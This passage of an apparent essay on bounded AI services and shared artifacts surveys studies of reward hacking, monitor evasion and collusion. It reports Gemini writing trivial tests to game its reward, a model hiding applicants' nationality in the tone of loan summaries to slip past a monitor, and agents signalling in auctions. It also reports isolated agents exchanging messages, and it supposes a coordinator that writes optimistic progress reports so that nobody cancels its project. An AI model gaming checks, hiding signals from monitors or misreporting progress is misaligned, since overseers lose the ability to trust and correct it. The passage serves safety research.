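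The study also found that a text reached about 41% of the agents in its community and 6% of those outside. Some of that gap comes from the method, which counted handing over a text as one sign that two agents belonged to the same community. The lines of descent depend on a language model's judgement of what influenced what. Texts were also not the only link between generations, since agents whose lives overlapped could talk. The observers recorded the most shared norms per community where texts were invisible. *TerraLingua* is good evidence that agents will extend what dead predecessors wrote, but weaker evidence about whether the result is useful.

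Tasks with a definite right answer test usefulness better. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of records of what agents saw and did while solving tasks. Other agents, running on 34 different models, could search the store in the middle of their own tasks and retrieve five consecutive steps from an agent that had been in a similar position. The agents didn't communicate in any other way, and the researchers didn't train them to work together.

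On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, success rose from 47% without the store to 55% with it, and to 64% when the researchers added a ranking program trained to predict which records would help. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, success rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more of the 88 test tasks. Agents also needed slightly fewer steps on average on both benchmarks.

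Agents benefited from the records of weaker models as well as stronger ones, and Kim and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage for records from stronger models. When they allowed agents to retrieve records only from other types of chore, success on ALFWorld was still about 60%. On that test, results also improved steadily as the store of records grew. So an agent can learn from work that a different system did for a different purpose.

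The researchers stored only successful records, which they could do because the benchmarks score every attempt. A firm's repository has no such filter, so the payroll script with its rounding error would have gone in. The researchers' design also doesn't address contributors who deliberately add harmful records.

### Progress files and feature lists

AI companies already use shared stores for long coding jobs, because large projects don't fit in a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

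The company asked its Claude models to build a copy of its chat website and saw two common failures. Some sessions tried to build everything at once and ran out of room halfway through a feature. The next session found undocumented, half-working code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened. Later in a project, a session would find that a lot was already working and declare the job finished. Summarizing the old conversation for the next session didn't solve the problem, partly because the summaries weren't always clear.

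Anthropic handled this by giving the first session a different job from the rest. The first session sets up the store: a script that starts the software, a progress file where sessions log their work, and a repository with an initial commit (a saved set of changes with a note attached). It also writes a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website, and marks them all as failing. Every later session is supposed to make limited progress and leave the code tidy enough for someone new to it to continue.

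According to a summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, each later session reads the progress file and commit history, picks one feature, builds it, tests it in a real browser, commits the change and updates the feature list. In that list, it may change only the field that records whether a feature passes. This restriction keeps a session from dropping a difficult feature or redefining it as something easier.

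The list addresses the weakness of progress notes that the theorem exposes. Sessions that saw working code and concluded that the project was complete mistook a trace for a guarantee. A pass mark that requires a browser test is better evidence than a sentence in a log, although a session can still run a poor test or misread the result.

Some of this machinery may be temporary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later post, warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. The company had added context resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the end of its context window. Better models may need fewer reminders and work for longer at a time. But a new session still has no information about what an earlier one did unless it receives some record of it.

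### A compiler from two thousand sessions

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a much larger project. Carlini, a researcher at the company, wanted to find out how much its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do with little supervision. He asked it to write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux operating system.

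The harness was a few lines of code that started a Claude session, waited for it to end and started another, without limit. Sixteen of these loops ran in parallel. Each session began in a fresh, isolated environment with a copy of the repository, and had no memory of earlier sessions. Its instructions were to divide the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

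No session directed the others, and Carlini built no way for them to message each other. To claim a task, a session wrote a small text file into a folder of current tasks. If two sessions tried to claim the same task, the repository software accepted the first claim and the second session had to choose another. When a session finished, it merged its changes with the other sessions' and deleted the file. Sessions also kept notes on the state of the project and, when stuck on a bug, often recorded the fixes that had failed. This is stigmergy in nearly its original form, except that the traces are in English and the sessions can reason about them.

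Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the loops produced a compiler of 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The average session cost about $10, contributed about 50 lines to the final compiler, and lasted less than three hours, even assuming all sixteen loops ran day and night. The compiler can build a working Linux for three processor families, as well as several large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

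It also has clear shortcomings:

- It can't produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The result came to over 60 kilobytes against a limit of 32, so the compiler hands this part to GCC, an established compiler.
- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
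- The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.
- It fails on some projects and can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini rates it as reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

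Coordination through the repository broke down once, when the agents tried to build Linux. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each session could pick a different one. But building Linux was a single huge task, and all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the extra fifteen added nothing. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of most of the Linux files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the smaller group. Different agents could then find different bugs and work on them separately, although their abilities had not changed.

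Carlini spent most of his own effort on changes of this kind. He collected test suites, wrote checks for recurring mistakes, shortened the test output so it wouldn't fill the context window, and added automatic checks when sessions began to break each other's work. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because a skilled person spent two weeks improving the environment in which the agents wrote the code.

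Bounded sessions can sustain a project of indefinite length. The loop had no built-in last session, so the work could have continued for as long as Carlini paid for it, whether or not it was still improving the compiler. Nothing in the project suggests that the sessions pursued an aim of their own. They chose their own next steps, usually the most obvious ones, but Carlini chose the project, wrote the prompt and decided which tests counted. The project would probably have gone much the same way if each session had been indifferent to the finished compiler.

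The lasting aim was in the prompt and the tests, just as the aim of Anthropic's chat website was in its list of 200 features. Such files remain when a session ends, and every new session takes its direction from them. A person, or a service with some reason to do so, could change a few lines in them and redirect weeks of work by sessions that have no memory of the earlier version.

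## Does a bounded service have any reason to shape what later services find?

A limit on running time wouldn't have stopped one of Carlini's sessions from changing the shared tests or notes to redirect later sessions. So it matters whether a bounded service would gain anything by doing this.

A service has an incentive to cause an effect if causing it would raise the service's score. The payroll script had no incentive to round as it did, but training makes a system steadily better at producing effects that raise its score. A stock of software full of accidental quirks is a nuisance, but it would be much harder to trust if thousands of services had each learned to shape it in ways that raised their own scores.

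### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue in detail that a bounded system can lack any incentive to shape what later services find. They designed a learning algorithm called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which is "myopic" in that it chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.

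BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, however intelligent it is. In causal terms, a system has an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize. The door blocks every path that runs from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

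The physical arrangement isn't quite enough, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works and could learn it wrongly. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if somebody changes that number after the episode. That conclusion could fit all its experience if nobody had ever tampered with the memory. BoMAI might then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory.

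To make such beliefs unlikely, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Assuming that tracking the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, they prove that the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to models that give it a reason to meddle outside approaches 0 as *β* does.

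The theorem describes only what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before that. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run. But the basic argument about the door doesn't depend on those details, and it applies fairly well to the payroll service. If the service's score is final at delivery, nothing that happens in the seventh year can raise it.

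In the same setup, this does little to limit effects. People would build BoMAI to get answers they could use, such as proposals for cancer research, and the operator carries those answers out of the room. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or not. If the operator asked for a payroll script and installed it at the firm, the script would run 120 times, as before. Their diagram also shows how one episode affects the next, with the operator leaving, the world changing, and an operator returning to the room with new requests.

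BoMAI's incentives during the episode can also affect what it produces. The operator rewards a solution that seems right, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. A payroll service with the same incentive would write scripts that pass the client's checks. It would gain nothing from adding a hidden flaw or from removing one the client couldn't see.

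### Scoring a service on later results

The incentive comes back if the score depends on what happens after delivery. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA* with a language model that writes something in one step and uses it in the next. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

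Researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, short programming problems. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem. A second copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program and earned up to one point, depending on how many of its own tests the program passed. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much.

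In one problem, a program must decide whether three side lengths form an isosceles triangle. A model could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" would pass every one. Suppose a varied set of tests is harder and the program passes only seven of ten. Ignoring some small penalties, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains both steps on the total, therefore rewards the model for writing easy tests.

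In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too simple, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests it hadn't written.

Farquhar and colleagues propose instead to train each step only on its own reward, a method they call MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful an action is likely to be later and adds that judgement to the immediate reward, without waiting to see what happens. In the triangle example, both sets of tests would earn the same 0.1, so training wouldn't favour the easy ones. MONA and ordinary training used the same grades. Over ten training runs with each method, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward than ordinarily trained models but wrote better programs. Models tried the easy-test strategy under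 both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. Still, the tests are a small example of a persistent artifact, since one step wrote them and the next relied on them. When the later step's result counted toward the score, training changed what that step found.

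Both steps in that experiment used the same model, so one could object that separate services would have no reason to help each other. Another of the study's experiments answers that objection. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

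With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income when she was English.

MONA prevented this when the first step's reward came from a judgement of the summary itself. The researchers then gave each summary to a second model, which was no longer learning, and based the summary's reward on the quality of that model's loan decision. The hidden signals came back. The first model still trained on a single step and received no reward for its own later steps, but it learned to shape what a different model read.

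A developer might build something close to that arrangement without thinking much about it. If a vendor trained its coding service on how well later services managed to extend the code, the coding service would have an incentive to influence those services. Much of that influence would be good, since clear code is easier to extend. But comments that persuaded a reviewing service to approve everything would also raise the coding service's score.

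Vendors will be tempted to do this because later results are often the best evidence of quality. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can reduce performance, because a system trained with it won't learn strategies that work for reasons its overseer couldn't foresee. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose failures people can still mostly detect and correct.

Using a forecast instead of the actual result removes some of the danger, but how much depends on what the forecaster predicts. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market that estimates how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so reward the trick. A forecasting service used to judge the payroll script's seventh year would need to predict harm to the staff, because a prediction of client satisfaction would have favoured the original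 script.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have tendencies from other parts of its training, and a myopic system can happen to take an action that is rewarded now and sets up a reward hack later. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. That seems right for any one service, but an economy of services would have many more chances for accidents.

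### Selecting services by how they perform over time

A developer can also bring the incentive back without changing how any service is scored. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what readers like, or by changing readers to make them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

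In their simplest test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Each round, it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

"Cooperating" means giving up reward now to improve what the learner finds later. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −½ a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic learner considers only the current round, so it should defect, and in the experiments simple myopic learners almost always did.

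The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. It runs several learners side by side, compares them at regular intervals and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but with large populations, many came to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate was more likely to start a round in a good position, so it scored well and population-based training copied it.

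Cooperation sometimes appeared even without an outer process. In three of five runs, a standard myopic method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and received a reward of 0, while most of its defections followed defection and received −½. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

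Drexler's model includes such an outer process, since services monitor quality, pool experience and upgrade other services. Suppose a vendor runs five versions of its coding service for three months, each with its own group of clients, and then replaces the worst version with a copy of the best. Each job's score is final at delivery. A version that leaves helpful notes will still do better on its later jobs, and so will one that writes peculiar code that only it can easily extend. The vendor would select for both habits without intending to.

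Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investments benefit whichever learner comes next. In the simple games, this cut cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer process, though cooperation was still as high as 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Context swapping also didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made predictions improve faster and readers' interests drift further.

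The vendor could similarly rotate its versions among clients. Helpful notes would then benefit rival versions just as much, so leaving them would no longer give a version an advantage. A style that only one version could read would still be a problem, because copies of that version would benefit whenever they returned to the code. The remedy also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, which isn't true of repositories that borrow each other's code.

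### Can a shared store help services collude?

If several services gained from the same change to a store, they might work together to make it. Drexler discusses collusion because he wants AI systems to check one another. In his proposal, several systems suggest answers to a question and others criticise those answers. A familiar objection is that very intelligent systems would collude to deceive the people asking.

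He replies that collusion is fragile and that designers can easily create conditions that disrupt it. The table lists these conditions and adds how a shared store might affect each one.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Likely effect of a shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | None |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can spoil it | None |
| Similar histories and objectives | Diverse histories and objectives | Gives the systems some history in common |
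| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Can make decisions repeated and visible |
| Common knowledge of these conditions | Little common knowledge | Can spread this knowledge |

Drexler considers the disruptive conditions both natural and safe. Good answers call for diverse systems, and any one critic could expose a deception. Developers would also normally use fixed copies of a system that keep no memory between problems, so each copy makes what he calls a "history-blind, single-move" decision. Such a system can't reward a partner for earlier help or punish a betrayal.

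If a shared repository records who proposed each change and who approved it, a reviewing service can look up how a coding service has behaved before. The services can then base decisions on past behavior without either needing a memory of its own.

A record of the past doesn't by itself make collusion worthwhile. Suppose that in each round two services earn 3 points each if they collude and 1 point each if both are honest, while a service that betrays a colluding partner earns 5. After a betrayal, both are honest from then on. Let *δ* be the weight of each round in a service's score relative to the round before. Continued collusion is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and betrayal is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so betrayal scores higher unless *δ* is at least ½. If a service's score ends with the episode, *δ* is 0, and betrayal scores higher no matter how complete the record is.

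The store therefore supplies the memory that collusion needs, but a concern for later rounds has to come from somewhere else, such as a developer who scores services on later results or selects versions by how they perform over months. In either case, services that look strictly bounded individually could behave as if they were playing a repeated game. A shared store weakens Drexler's argument less when developers also score services only on short-term results, a condition he doesn't state.

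He considers a harder case, in which superintelligent systems guess that others like themselves exist and collude without communicating. He answers that systems so capable would also guess that unlike systems exist, including critics with opposing objectives, and would see that deception was risky. This argument relies on real diversity among the systems. If most services in an economy were copies of a few models, colluding systems would have fewer unlike systems to worry about.

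There is little direct evidence on whether trained systems collude. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, where they could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. The models explored several ways of signalling, including a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant one thing and 0.01 another, but they always went back to competing. That fits Drexler's view that collusion is fragile, but the researchers suspect problems with their learning setup and call the results inconclusive.

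His argument also assumes that designers control what information each system receives. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files. People have to check in each case whether services share a store.

Critics can also lose their value without colluding. If the third reviewer of a payroll script reads that two others have approved the rounding, it may not check the rounding closely. Drexler suggests giving each system only the information relevant to its task, and for a reviewer that could exclude earlier verdicts.

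### Does coordination need a long episode?

Someone or something must also decide which services to use and in what order, and that work may be harder to bound than the small, single jobs discussed so far. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that a service trained to combine others for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

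Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply by dividing the coordinator into bounded services as well. They would then disagree about whether the divided version could compete with a single system, which Ngo doubts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and updated as he wrote. He doesn't see how separate services could share the task of understanding an idea like that.

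Persistent artifacts give Drexler a better reply than he had in 2019. A coordinator for the firm's new payroll system could work as the coding sessions did, taking ten minutes each morning to read the plan, assign the day's work and update the plan. The compiler project worked without a coordinator.

That project had extensive tests, though, and a person who kept improving the setup, whereas Ngo's example involves knowledge that is hard to write down. A note can replace memory only to the extent that it preserves what the next episode needs, and an overall impression of a difficult idea may be lost if it has to be written up every ten minutes. More capable models can probably write and read richer notes than those of 2019 could, so the range of projects that can be divided this way has very likely grown. It probably doesn't yet cover everything that a company's management does.

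Where the reply works, it weakens the safety argument in another way. That argument relies largely on the idea that a bounded service with ten minutes left has no use for a long plan. But the morning coordinator has a long plan available whenever it starts, and by following it, the coordinator contributes to something that no single episode could achieve.

How developers train the coordinator then matters more than how long it runs. If they score each morning's decisions on whether the payroll system is finished and working a year later, the coordinator has an incentive to influence every service and document that could affect the result. It might learn to write optimistic progress reports so that nobody cancels the project. If an overseer instead judges each morning's decisions by whether they look sensible, the coordinator loses that incentive, but it also loses the chance to learn from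 results the overseer didn't expect. Unexpected results matter most in coordination, so developers will probably find scoring that ignores later results hardest to accept there.

### Selection among the artifacts themselves

Even if every service is myopic and no developer selects services by their later performance, some artifacts will spread more than others. People and services copy scripts that are easy to find and seem to work, and delete those that cause trouble. Over time this favours whatever traits lead to copying, whether or not anyone intended it.

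Suppose that coding services write two kinds of payroll script. When an overtime record is ambiguous, one kind stops and prompts a clerk, while the other silently rounds down. Clerks find the prompts annoying, so in each generation of scripts, firms copy the silent kind 20% more often than the other. If the silent kind starts as 1% of all scripts, it will be the majority after 26 generations and about 99% after 50. Nobody chose silent rounding as a policy, and the services that wrote the scripts gained nothing from this.

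These numbers are invented, and selection could equally favour good traits, since firms also copy scripts because they save time and pay people correctly. Selection can act only on differences that somebody notices or that affect copying in some other way. The silent script spreads because its rounding comes with a convenience that clerks notice. A flaw that didn't change anyone's experience of the script would spread or vanish by luck, or along with the rest of its file. Gurov found that most lines of code disappear along with a whole file or feature, which suggests that selection on small details inside a program is weak.

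Drexler expects tendencies of this kind in the economy as a whole and calls them tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light. He goes through the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list and finds that each arises from local incentives:

- **Self-preservation.** Software avoids being scrapped by providing a valuable service without disrupting its own operation.
- **Keeping goals intact.** Users want software to keep doing what it is for, and security services protect it from tampering.
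- **Greater intelligence and better technology.** Competition drives a great many separate research tasks, each of them bounded.
- **Acquiring resources.** Systems get resources by competing to provide services, or through theft and fraud.

He argues that none of this amounts to a will. Today's global economy shows all the same tendencies, and treating it as an agent may sometimes be useful but doesn't make it one. He also thinks it is circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals, because only something already an agent would do that.

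This is a good answer to the fear of a hidden superintelligent planner. A planner could foresee that people meant to replace silent scripts and try to stop them, but selection has no foresight, so the firms could reverse the trend by changing which scripts they copy.

The lack of such a reason is a weaker answer to the objection about lasting influence, which doesn't depend on the service intending anything. Bacteria don't plan to resist antibiotics, but resistance spreads because the drugs kill the bacteria that lack it. Farquhar and colleagues use the same comparison to warn that training AI systems against a weak monitor can favour behaviour that the monitor misses. Firms that deleted only the scripts their checks had flagged would likewise be left with flaws that those checks couldn't detect.

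## Do flaws compound as outputs pile up?

A store of software can get worse even if nothing favours bad scripts over good ones, because every episode adds to it and few additions are perfect. AI systems now add a great deal. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) note in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that Google and Microsoft each disclosed in 2025 that AI was writing more than 20% of their new code. In April 2026 Google said the share of its new code generated by AI was 75%, and Anthropic said its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Both 2026 figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools.

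A firm might check every contribution and accept only those whose flaws are too small to matter on their own. Thousands of these contributions may still make an unacceptable whole, depending on how their flaws relate to one another.

### Cancelling, adding up and multiplying

If the payroll script had rounded overtime to the nearest quarter of an hour instead of always rounding down, some people would gain up to seven minutes a month and others would lose up to seven. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel, because the typical size of their total grows only with the square root of the number of errors. A typical monthly error of about 4.3 minutes per person would become 4.3 × √400, or 86 minutes, across the firm's 400 people. Over ten years, the total would typically be off by about 16 hours.

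The staff lose about 5,600 hours over the same period if times are rounded down. Every error has the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to the number of errors. A reviewer looking at a single payslip would find a discrepancy of a few minutes under either rule.

Flaws can also stop accumulating because someone removes them. If services add 100 flaws a month, and people or other services remove a tenth of the existing ones each month, the total levels off at 1,000, because removals then equal additions. Without removal, it would reach 12,000 in ten years.

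Flaws multiply when later work copies them or depends on them in a way that produces new ones. The branching model described earlier also applies to flaws. If each flaw leads to an average of 0.05 further flaws in every round of development, the number of flaws grows by 5% a round and is more than eleven times as large after 50 rounds. If people also remove 10% of the flaws each round, the number shrinks.

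Many software defects can't cancel out. Errors in overtime figures can offset each other because a figure can be too high or too low, but a crash in the tax module doesn't make up for a crash in the pension module. Suppose the full payroll system needs all of its 600 features to work, and each one independently has a 99.9% chance of working. The chance that all of them work is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. A firm that accepted each feature at 99.9% would still have about a 45% chance of a faulty system, and only later correction would help.

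### Why services may share their mistakes

Even numerical errors cancel only if they are reasonably independent. Two services built on one model share weights and training examples. If overtime is usually rounded down in those examples, both services will probably round it down too, and using both won't cancel the error.

Different models' errors also overlap more than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which is worrying because firms will want to use those. The measure ignores questions that both models answer correctly, so shared correct answers don't inflate it. But some wrong answers are nearly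 right, and any capable model may be prone to choosing them, so part of the overlap could be fairly harmless.

A little correlation goes a long way. If the errors of *n* services each have variance *s*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*s*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the services' errors had a correlation of *ρ* = 0.2 (an invented figure), averaging a hundred services would reduce the error only as much as averaging about five independent ones. Adding more services would barely help, because the variance of the average can't fall below *ρs*².

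Shared errors weaken correction for the same reason. A reviewing service is less useful if it tends to accept the same mistakes as the service that wrote the code.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines whether flaws accumulate in real software projects. The researchers studied Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files, run commands and test its own work. Projects often store instructions for Cursor in special files, so the researchers dated adoption from the first such file. They matched 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 projects of similar age, activity and growth that had not adopted it.

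Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups. For example, if complexity rose by 60% in adopting projects and by 13% in comparable ones, the estimated effect of adoption would be an increase of about 42% (1.60/1.13). This works only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without adoption. The researchers couldn't prove that, but the groups did not diverge significantly before adoption.

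Developers in the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. Commits rose by 55% that month and 14.5% the next. After two months the gain in speed had disappeared, but two declines in quality remained. There were 30% more warnings on average from a program that checks code for likely problems, and complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, was 42% higher. Duplication showed no significant change.

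Much of this came from growth in the codebases. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. More code brought more warnings, roughly as it would have without Cursor, as one would expect if flaws add up rather than compound. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects growing similarly, so the agent's code probably was harder to follow. But complexity scores were designed for human code and might overstate the problem for code that other agents will maintain.

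The study also tested for the reverse effect and found that projects with more warnings and complexity later produced less code. The researchers call this a self-reinforcing cycle. By their estimate, though, complexity would have to triple or warnings rise fivefold to cancel the gain in speed, and neither increased nearly that much. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

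The researchers couldn't see how heavily each project used Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, which is evidence that Cursor caused them. But the agents of 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and volunteers on open-source projects may review code less systematically than companies do.

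### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier choices. It contains 36 programming problems that unfold over three to eight steps each, 196 steps in all. At each step, an agent starts in a fresh environment with a new specification and the code from the previous step, but without the earlier conversation. This setup is almost the same as a bounded service working from a shared store.

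In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool handles only Python files at first. The agent then adds JavaScript and C++, followed by more sophisticated search patterns and automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties the whole program to Python at the start will have to rewrite a lot of it later. The specification doesn't mention the later steps, and the agent never sees the tests.

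The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. Each function's weight is its number of independent paths times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight held by functions with more than ten paths. Suppose one function has 16 paths and 100 lines, for a weight of 160, and ten others each have two paths and nine lines, for a weight of 6 each. Erosion is then 160/220, or 73%. Such a program may work well, but most changes to it will involve one difficult function.

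Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complicated functions in a program increased from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 by giving each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches. Across all runs, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed. Agents mostly made the code worse by repeating structures already in it, which is the clearest sign of copying in any of these studies.

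No agent got through any problem without failing a test. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. Tests from earlier steps stay in force, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. Counting only the tests for each new step, GPT 5.5 passed them all at 28.1% of the steps. The share of steps at which agents got the core features working fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per step more than doubled. Part of that decline may be due to harder specifications at later steps rather than bad code.

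For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row is the least reliable, because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history is a sampled commit. Code written by people also gets worse over time more often than not, so agents seem to speed up a decline that is already common.

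Asking for better code helped mainly at the start. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, quality started higher but declined at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem with this prompt, so decay isn't inevitable.

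Newer OpenAI models also did better, with average erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT 5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT 5.4 and 0.49 for GPT 5.5. Anthropic's models showed no such trend, with 0.70 for Opus 4.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released more capable models, whose output may not decay at the same rate.

The experiment leaves out most of what corrects code in practice. Nobody reviewed the programs or reported bugs, and no step was set aside for cleanup, whereas Carlini's compiler project gave some agents the standing job of removing duplicate code. The results are therefore best read as a measure of what happens without correction.

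### What coding assistants add and remove

Liu and colleagues examined what happens when flaws can be corrected. They collected 302,600 commits by five AI assistants, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor, in 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. They ran automatic checks on the code before and after each commit to see which problems it introduced or fixed, then looked for the introduced problems in the latest version of each project.

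About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366 problems. Most were "code smells", features such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without breaking it. In the same commits, the assistants introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817, a net reduction of about 7,000. This goes against the idea that AI-written code always makes a codebase messier. But the margin is under 2%, and the counting rules slightly favour a reduction, because a new problem counted only if it was on a line the commit had changed, while any old problem that disappeared counted as fixed.

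The result was worse for more serious problems. The assistants introduced more correctness errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. In one popular project, the assistant Devin added a call that used a variable named "cache" without defining it, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. An assistant can remove an unused variable without understanding the rest of the program, but many correctness and security problems come from not understanding it.

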